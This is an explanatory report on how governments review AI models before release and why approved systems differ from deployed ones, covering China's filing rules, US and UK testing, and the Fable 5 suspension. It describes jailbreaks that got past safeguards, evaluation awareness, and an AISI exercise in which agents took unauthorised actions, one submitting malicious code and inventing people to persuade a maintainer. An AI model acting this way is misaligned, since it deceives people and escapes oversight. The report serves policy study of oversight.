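# Pre-release regulatory review of AI models and the gap between submitted and deployed behaviour

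## What does a pre-release review of an AI model examine?

In a pre-release review, a government, or someone acting on its behalf, examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system before the public can use it. Reviewers try to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it gives unlawful answers, and how well its filters resist attempts to bypass them. Some governments can block a launch, while others can only report their findings. Either way, the reviewer sees one version of the system for a limited time, while the company that built it continues to work on it.

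Suppose a regulator tests a chatbot in March, finds its answers acceptable and approves it. In April the company notices that its filter blocks many harmless medical questions, so it loosens the filter. In May the approval still stands and the chatbot has the same name, but it now fully answers some questions it refused in March. The underlying model has not changed. The version the regulator examined is the submitted system, and the version users reach in May is the deployed system. Any difference in behaviour between the two, whatever its cause, is a submission gap.

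### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot is built around its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model continues a piece of text. Users never reach the weights directly. When someone types a question, the company's software first puts a system prompt in front of it, which gives hidden instructions in ordinary language about the role to play and the subjects to avoid. A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, screens the question and often the answer, and blocks or redirects some of them. A router may pick which of several models will reply. Retrieval software may add web pages or company files to the question, and tools may let the model run code or operate a website. Requests arrive through the surface, which is either an app or an application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses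 to send them.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to an AI system into three groups. Model-layer changes alter the weights. System-layer changes alter prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing or the amount of computation used for each answer. Surface-layer changes affect the app and the API, which can differ from each other in version, system prompt or filter without public notice. Abraham and Bucknall point out that existing governance rules mostly apply to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

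A product can keep its name when any of these layers changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The name referred to whichever model was current rather than to a snapshot, which is one fixed version. Behaviour can also differ when the weights are identical. Companies that host a model can run it at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can affect its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only one disclosed the precision it used. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's API does not have, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on which service a customer uses. A sentence added to a system prompt can stop a chatbot from discussing a whole subject, and a chatbot that searches the web will answer differently once its search index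 no longer includes a source.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much one layer can do by itself. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders, had some safeguards lifted. Fable 5, for everyone, had classifiers that sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These were requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. The classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they also caught harmless questions. The day after launch, a reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the older model answered. The same question produced a normal reply by the time Understanding AI published the reporter's article, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

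Larger changes began on June 12, when the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Fable 5 came back on July 1 under the same name with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company replaced the biology classifier on August 7, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. By then, the fallback model was Opus 5. A user who asked Fable 5 to interpret a blood test would probably have received an answer from Opus 4.8 in June and from Fable 5 itself in August.

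The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the July change. For the August change, Anthropic describes its own checks and comments from outside experts, but mentions no government test.

### Who tests, and who can stop a release

Reviews take four main forms. The strictest is a licence, which requires a company to show that its system is safe and get a regulator's permission before releasing it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the United States could license AI, with separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and opening an API. It draws on the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The aviation regulator issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for the right to manufacture copies. The second certificate addresses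 aviation's version of the gap between what is submitted and what is deployed. A software company can copy weights perfectly, but the prompts, filters and tools around each copy vary, so an AI licence would have to state which of those it covers.

In a filing, the provider submits its service and supporting documents to an authority before launch. China uses this procedure, called *bei'an*, for generative AI services open to the public. The provider does much of the testing itself, but the cyberspace regulator can hold up a launch by not accepting the filing, so the procedure is closer to a licence than the word "filing" suggests.

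The European Union's AI Act uses conformity assessment, a procedure from product-safety law, for systems it classes as high-risk. An assessor checks the system against a list of legal requirements and documents the result. Often the company assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies, but for certain categories an independent body must do the assessment. When a company assesses itself, no official has to see the system before it goes on sale. The authorities can mostly intervene only afterwards, for example by ordering the system's withdrawal.

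Under voluntary government testing, the developer decides whether to release a model. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary". In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

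The government can still stop a model by other means. It took Fable 5 offline with export controls, imposed under separate powers ten days after that order and three days after the model's release. CAISI's testers have no veto, but their findings, or anyone else's, can still reach officials with the power to block a model.

The form of review also affects the legal consequences of a later change. If a licence specifies a filter, loosening it may breach the licence. A developer that took part in a voluntary test breaks no rule by retraining its classifier afterwards, unless it promised not to.

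### Four causes of a submission gap

Any of the four causes of a gap between a system's approved and public behaviour can be innocent, even though deceit is the first explanation that comes to mind. Only three of them have an obviously dishonest form.

One reason a deployed model may behave differently from the one reviewed is that the company submitted a different version. A dishonest company could give the regulator an unusually cautious version and release another. Perhaps more often, the versions differ because a pre-release review has to begin while engineers are still working on the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both governments' testers several early versions of its classifiers so that they could find faults in time to fix them. Published results may also come from a version other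 than the one released. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 gives some dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal snapshots, some of them with safeguards removed.

A company may also submit the right version and then change it. Most of the reasons are routine, such as a filter that blocks too much, a cheaper way of running the model, or a newly discovered bug. Any regulator would want some of these changes. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. It may only reflect carelessness, but it is deceitful if the company tightened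 a filter for the review, intending to loosen it afterwards.

Submitted and deployed behaviour can also differ when the system has not changed, because the public uses it differently from the testers. A reviewer who asks short questions in one language through the API learns little about how the model behaves in long conversations in another language through the app. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that tests before release give only a narrow view for this reason. Teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software put very different demands on the same model, people adapt to the answers they get, and uses appear that nobody planned for. Their example is Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016. A gap that arises this way does not usually involve deceit.

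Some behaviour is also so rare that a reviewer would have to know where to look to find it. Anthropic planned to launch Fable 5 with a safeguard that would worsen its answers to requests aimed at building competing models. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would be invisible to users, would work by methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, and would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. A tester who drew 1,000 requests at random from real use would have about a one-in-four chance of including an affected one, and would then have to notice that the answer was worse than it should be. Anthropic had disclosed the plan in its safety documentation, so this was not a case of misleading a regulator. After an outcry, it switched within about a day to openly handing such requests to Opus 4.8.

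The remaining cause is that the system behaves differently because somebody is testing it. People can build this in on purpose. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. With language models it can happen without anyone intending it, since a model may recognise signs that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concedes that test results may not carry over to real use if a model is sufficiently aware of being tested. It compares how often the model remarked that it was in a test during safety tests and during ordinary use, and reports similar rates except in one test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. It adds that a model's silence about being tested is no evidence that it is unaware. A company can therefore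 be honest with the regulator and still submit a system whose test results are misleading.

### Reviewing capabilities and reviewing safeguards

Testers sometimes ask for a version of the model that differs from the public one. A capability review is meant to establish the most that a model could do in the wrong hands, such as whether it can find and exploit an unknown software flaw. If a classifier blocks a request, the tester can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. This matters because filters can fail, and a company can lift them for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Some of these are "helpful-only"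 variants, which lack the usual tendency to refuse.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that a system under test can harm organisations that did not build, test or host it, and that relaxing safeguards to see what they suppress adds to the risk.

A safeguard review tests whether a member of the public could reach those capabilities, so the testers need the exact system that the public will get. OpenAI reports that Britain's institute found weaknesses in its product configuration that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. The institute found them by testing the whole product, and testing only the model or only the classifier would very likely have missed them. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of filters for AI biology assistants, examined two set-ups, each with an added filter, that seemed good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It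 attributed 55.3 points of that ability to blocking by the model's provider, and −4.3 and 0.0 points to the two added filters. A reviewer who approved either filter based on the combined result would have approved something that did nothing useful. The study recommends evaluating the whole path by which a user reaches the model.

Versions with fewer safeguards are still useful for developing attacks. Anthropic gave government testers a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected, so that the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and refine it against the more protected ones. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts while the British testers worked, so the submitted system had less protection than the deployed one. As OpenAI points out, real attackers would not have had that advantage, so some of the failures the testers found would have been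 much harder to reach in the public product.

A change made after the review can also make one kind of finding outdated but not the other. If the regulator measured in March what the chatbot's model could do with its filter off, that result still holds after the April change because the weights are the same, but if it measured how well the filter worked, the result describes a filter that is no longer used.

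## How does China test AI services before launch?

Under China's filing procedure, a company tests its service against pass marks in a national standard and sends the results to the regulator. The procedure is based mainly on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August.

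By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, and another 955 applications and functions had gone through a lighter procedure called registration. Both totals come from a CAC announcement of November 20, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). Filings have grown quickly, from 346 services at the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings and 435 registrations for the end of that year. September and October 2026 added 133 filings and 224 registrations, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). These are counts of services and functions, so they don't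 show how many different models or companies are involved.

### Which services need a filing

Article 2 of the Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The Chinese text, posted online as *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A multinational can therefore usually give its Chinese staff an internal chatbot without filing.

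Lawyers disagree about whether services for business customers count as "public", according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Some think that a closed service for a few named customers is not public. Others would include any standard product that a company sells to anyone who wants it, or that its customers build into something the public can use.

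Article 17 adds a security assessment and an "algorithm filing" for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Algorithm filing is a separate procedure that also applies to recommendation systems, and a chatbot may need both. The law firm considers a service more likely to fall under Article 17 if anyone can sign up or if users can publish and share its output.

Foreign companies rarely find it practical to offer an overseas model directly to the Chinese public. Most use a Chinese model through a Chinese subsidiary. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant, for example, uses a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Siemens filed its own model in December 2025.

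An app that directly calls a model already on the list needs only registration, which local regulators handle. A company that trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers for the public, generally needs a filing. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal commentary, a filing describes where the model came from, what data went into it, what it can do and how the company controls its risks. A registration relies on the model's existing filing and mainly covers who runs the app, which model it calls and how the operator will keep it safe. Once the app is live, the operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

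In 2026, China's police ministry inspected AI services that had been filed or registered, and its cybersecurity bureau found that many companies still wrongly believed the model developer's filing covered their own apps.

### What goes to the regulator

A filing starts with the provincial cyberspace office, which passes it to the CAC. After a service passes, the CAC publishes the service's filing number on its website, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's Industry and Information Technology Bureau.

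The central document is a safety assessment report, which follows TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The provider, or an outside firm it hires, marks the service as conforming, not conforming or exempt on each requirement and gives evidence for each answer. The provider must explain why the service falls short on any requirement and how it will fix the problem. If the service fails some requirements, the report's conclusion is "partially met", but TC260-003 has no rule that such an application must be rejected. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house report.

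It is less clear what officials test. TC260-003 gives them a "reference" for judging a service, and the 2025 standard that followed it is just as general on this point. Neither document requires officials to run a particular test themselves or specifies how the provincial offices and the CAC should divide the checking.

The 2025 standard has an appendix that an outside examiner could use. Under it, the examiner reads the company's records, interviews the staff who monitor the service and looks for required notices on its website. The examiner is told to type test questions into the service only when checking intellectual property.

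### The question banks and pass marks

That 2025 standard is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The prefix GB/T means that it is a recommended national standard. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the full text. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with police and cybersecurity institutes, so some of the companies under review helped write the tests.

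The tests cover a list of 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the political system or damage to the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include trade secrets, defamation, privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider writes its own bank of questions covering the list and judges the model's answers to a sample of them. It also writes a bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should not.

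| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The numbers are the same in TC260-003 and the 2025 standard, but the rounds of the first test differ. Under the 2025 standard, the provider runs that test twice, once with people judging the answers and once with keywords or a classifier. TC260-003 required three rounds because keywords and classifiers were used separately.

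The questions a model should not refuse are about China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. But the standard doesn't define a refusal, so an assessor has to decide how to count an answer that changes the subject.

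Providers have a lot of freedom in choosing questions. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others, which comes to 1,130. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 freely, and could fill them with easy ones. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Nothing requires the questions in the final assessment to be new to the model, so a good score may partly reflect practice on the same questions.

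The 2025 standard is stricter than TC260-003 in some ways and looser in others. Its question banks must cover every language the service supports and every type of output, such as images or audio. But only the 90% pass mark remains in the main text, while the refusal thresholds and the sizes of the banks and samples have moved to an appendix "for reference". The standard also drops the requirement that providers building on someone else's foundation model use one the regulator has on file, although the registration procedure still assumes that they do. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter provisions will be easy to enforce while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

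The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a provider with a poor model can't reach it by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. But the score doesn't measure how well the filter works, even though users get the model and the filter together. To assess the filter, the examiner relies mostly on the company's documents.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

Suppose a provider samples 1,000 answers and needs 900 to be acceptable. A model that gives a bad answer 12% of the time will produce about 120 bad answers in a typical sample, with a standard deviation of about 10. If each answer is independent, the model will produce 100 or fewer bad answers, and so pass, about 3% of the time. A model that fails 8% of the time will pass about 99% of the time. The sample is therefore large enough to separate models on either side of the 10% limit fairly well.

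Repeated attempts weaken the test. With 20 fresh samples, the 12% model has more than a 40% chance of passing at least once. Neither document requires providers to report failed attempts.

The bigger limitation is that the pass mark allows some bad answers. A model that fails 2% of the time will have about 20 bad answers in its sample and is practically certain to pass. Over a million answers to similar questions, it will produce about 20,000 bad ones. Ordinary users mostly ask harmless questions, so the rate in daily use should be much lower than on a test designed to provoke bad answers. But more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to figures in ABC Color, so even a very low rate would produce many bad answers.

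### Registration or licence?

Observers disagree about whether a filing is a licence or just a registration, where the government records that a service exists. The legal texts give some support to the registration view. Article 17 of the Measures requires an assessment and an algorithm filing rather than a permit. According to the Guangzhou guide, the algorithm rules let a company submit its details up to ten working days after it starts offering the service. The company carries out the safety assessment itself and can admit failures in it. Officials are also letting many services through, with about 50 new filings a month during 2026.

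In practice, filing looks more like licensing. A company launching a new service that falls under the security-assessment rules generally has to submit its report first, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. It gets a filing number only after the service passes, and it can be punished for operating without one. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau called filing an admission procedure in its December 6, 2026 notice on the year's inspections, but added that filing is not proof of safety. The technology news site ITHome (IT之家) published the details in *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

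Apple may have waited almost 13 months for admission. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, completed its filing on July 8, 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616, which look like a date in June 2025. That may be when Apple applied, but the digits could also belong to an earlier step.

On the available evidence, a filing works as a licence to enter the market. The licence is weak because it doesn't tie the company to the exact system it submitted. The number of applications that officials reject or leave unanswered would better show whether filing works as a licence, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) includes only completed filings in its totals.

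### Changes after launch

Some changes to a service should send the company back to the regulator. Article 17 covers changes to an algorithm filing as well as the original submission. Separate rules on security assessments generally require a new report before launch when new technology significantly changes a service. After an "important" model update, GB/T 45654-2025 requires the company to repeat its safety assessment in-house and keep the records, but not to notify anyone.

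It is hard to decide which changes count as major or important. According to the Mondaq commentary, there is no published threshold for how much fine-tuning (further training on new data) a company can do on a filed model before the result counts as a new model that needs its own filing. System-layer changes, such as writing new prompts or connecting the model to a set of documents, normally do not affect the filing.

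Some changes to a deployed system result from following the standard. Its appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, updated at least once a week. If a provider uses the same library in its live filter, the deployed system will differ from the submitted one within a week of the assessment. A regulator is unlikely to want the library frozen, because new slang and events constantly create more ways to ask a forbidden question.

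A filing number can apparently stay the same through many versions of a model. In autumn 2026, the official records for several iPhones sold in China listed a number for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, that ends in 20230901. If those digits are a date, the number was three years old, and Alibaba had released several generations of Qwen since then. Officials may have examined the later versions without changing the number, but a customer can't tell from the number which version they examined.

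### Monitoring and punishment

Once a service is running, the Measures require its provider to stop producing and transmitting any illegal content it discovers, remove that content and adjust the model. The standard also requires monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, a channel for complaints, and rules for suspending users who keep entering banned material.

Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes an emergency guide that the standards committee issued that September for incidents such as grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks. Providers should report these incidents to the authorities immediately if they occur five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. Five incidents in a day is very low compared with the 100 unacceptable answers that a model may give in its assessment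 and still pass, although most of those answers would be far less serious.

Enforcement has concentrated on companies that skipped the procedure and on content that broke the rules. In April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign whose first targets included unfiled models and weak filters. According to the Mondaq commentary on filings, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, for violations of all types. In June 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, because its characters had produced vulgar content.

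The police inspections of 2026 came closer to testing whether companies keep their written commitments. More than 60% of the inspected firms had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and over 200 services had not carried out a legally required cybersecurity programme. At one leading developer, suppliers chose and trained the data labellers without the developer's knowledge. Some firms' privacy agreements didn't match their practices. The bureau's most relevant finding for the submission gap was that most operators put their resources into stopping the model from producing unacceptable content but lacked verifiable controls over its output. The published accounts don't include the number of firms inspected, so the 60% could represent a few dozen companies or several hundred.

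None of these accounts names a service that the authorities punished for departing from its filing, possibly because officials rarely need to prove a departure. A chatbot that produces banned content breaks the rules whether or not the submitted system would have done the same, and showing a court or a company one bad answer is much easier than reconstructing a model from two years earlier. However, a company can weaken a safeguard after its assessment without officials objecting until somebody notices the results.

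### When anyone can download the weights

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, run a public chatbot and also publish model weights for anyone to download. The filing covers the service. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model and its trained behaviour, but not the developer's keyword library, hidden instructions, monitoring staff or power to suspend accounts.

Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the test questions, which is low enough to pass, and the filter on the developer's website catches three-quarters of them. Website visitors then get bad answers to 2% of such questions, while people running the downloaded model get bad answers to 8%. The website can also be less helpful than the downloaded model, which may answer harmless questions about Chinese history that the filter blocks.

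A tester can find out where a refusal comes from by putting the same questions, in the same language, to the developer's app, its API and a local copy of the weights. The tester should ask each question several times, because answers vary. If the local copy answers a question the app blocks, the cause is probably a filter or a hidden instruction. If all three refuse, the refusal probably comes from training. The model versions and numerical precision have to match, or the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to censorship.

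Chinese law covers some uses of downloaded weights. A company that offers an unfiled open-source model to the mainland public needs its own filing. A provider that installs a model on phones must include a keyword filter, keep safety logs and send updates when the phone is online. The Measures do not cover people who run a model at home, or companies that use it only internally or offer it only to users abroad. The targets of the CAC's April 2026 campaign did include poor safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*.

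In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed a separate check on publishing model weights by adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. Open-source releases would receive automatic permission almost as soon as the developer reported them. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already completed the paperwork for open-source releases by October 22, according to a state-media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The ministries are concerned about sensitive technology being transferred abroad, such as AI that writes malicious code by itself. Permission to export a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a downloaded copy will refuse the questions that the filed service refuses.

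## How do the United States and Britain review frontier models before release?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law requiring developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. Both rely on voluntary agreements under which companies let government scientists test the most capable systems, known as frontier models, before release. American and British officials run their own tests, with no published pass mark, whereas Chinese companies test their own services against published pass marks.

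The American system for reviewing frontier models changed quickly in June 2026. Within four weeks, President Trump signed an order on early government access to models, export controls took one model offline three days after its launch, and officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back another.

### A small testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It cannot require developers to submit models, so its access depends on agreements with them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing work with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said at the time that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow tests after release and tests in classified settings.

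The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. In April 2026 the White House asked its director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign a few days into the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported. In November the centre still had only an acting head. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

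The centre used to publish some of its assessments. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing while the government carried out the new executive order, and to take down its May announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing internally but was still not publishing in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. As long as the assessments stay secret, outsiders can't compare the system the centre tested with the one users received.

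### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

The June order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. The Federal Register text requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access under the framework for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

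The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no time limit on the partner stage. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order leaves large gaps. Its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon isn't covered unless it is also good at hacking. The order's request for access to models doesn't mention their filters. The order also doesn't cover changes after release, so a developer could give the government a model in July and loosen its filter in September without departing from the order's text.

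The framework that agencies designed under the order may fill some of these gaps, but the public can't check. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the agencies finished it in early August and that the White House doesn't plan to release it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

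Axios reports that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models, whose weights anyone can download, after their release. This isn't a full exemption, because the government could still ask an American developer for access before the weights are published. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, points out that government action after a release won't always work, particularly for open-source models. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because customers reached it through services that the company controlled, but no developer can switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

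### What testers receive

Government testers often get more access than the public will. Anthropic has given American and British testers models with some or all of their safeguards removed, descriptions of how its safeguards work, lists of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited requests, and direct access to classifier scores. Testers can use a score to see how close the classifier came to blocking a request and adjust their next attempt. An ordinary attacker usually sees only whether the request got through.

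In 2025 this access helped testers find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one technique, so the successful review made the deployed system different from the submitted one.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year. AISI tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

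Testing AI models without their safeguards can affect people outside the test. In one AISI exercise, the testers deliberately gave AI agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI said the set-up did not reflect commercial use, but Anthropic still paused some external cyber evaluations.

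### What officials saw before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order and almost two months before the framework was due. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, describes what the British testers received.

For its capability review, AISI used simulated computer networks to test early checkpoints of Mythos 5, which are snapshots taken before the model was finished. The model broke all the way through one network in six of ten attempts, but did not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly protected business networks once it had a way in.

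AISI's safeguard review tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber filters. Within a few hours, testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably make it finish a long one. AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window". The tests were still running when Anthropic released the model.

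It is less clear what the American testers had access to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It doesn't say which US agency took part or which version of the filters that agency tested. American officials may have tested the filters that the public received on June 9, or only earlier ones.

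Some private testers took part in a public competition to attack an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with filters similar to Fable 5's. Testing a stand-in lets many more people look for weaknesses without early access to the new model, but an attack that fails on the stand-in might still succeed on Fable 5.

By June 11, Anthropic had changed the launch version, replacing its hidden safeguard against building rival models with a visible one. A government test that ended on June 8 would already have been slightly out of date.

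### The suspension

Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic and press reports. The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood the concern to be the Amazon researchers' report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary.

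Officials may have acted quickly rather than wait for a full analysis because Fable 5 contained a model that Anthropic itself considered too capable at hacking to release without filters, and someone had shown that the filters could fail. If the same technique had worked more widely, hundreds of millions of people would have had access to it.

Anthropic thought the response was far out of proportion. In its first statement, issued the same day, it described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known software flaws. In a longer account on June 30, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak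 would stop nearly all frontier releases.

If those comparisons are right, the Amazon report revealed little that an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere. But the comparisons come from the company whose product was offline, and the government has not published an analysis that outsiders could check them against. Anthropic's first statement also said that the jailbreaks disclosed to it were harmless or minor. AISI had described a technique that sounds more serious, which sometimes led the model through several malicious steps. Anthropic may have counted that as minor because the testers couldn't reliably complete a whole attack.

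AISI's jailbreak appeared in the system card on launch day and didn't stop the launch, but Amazon's led to a suspension three days later. No published rule explains why the two were treated differently. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. A shared scale would at least let a company guess which jailbreaks might lead to its product being taken off the market.

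### The return and later changes

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, after 19 days offline.

The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Fable 5's filters already had what the company calls a safety margin. They blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that weakened the filters slightly would still not get dangerous requests through. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique had unblocked only requests within this margin. The new classifier blocked the technique almost every time, but it also raised more false alarms.

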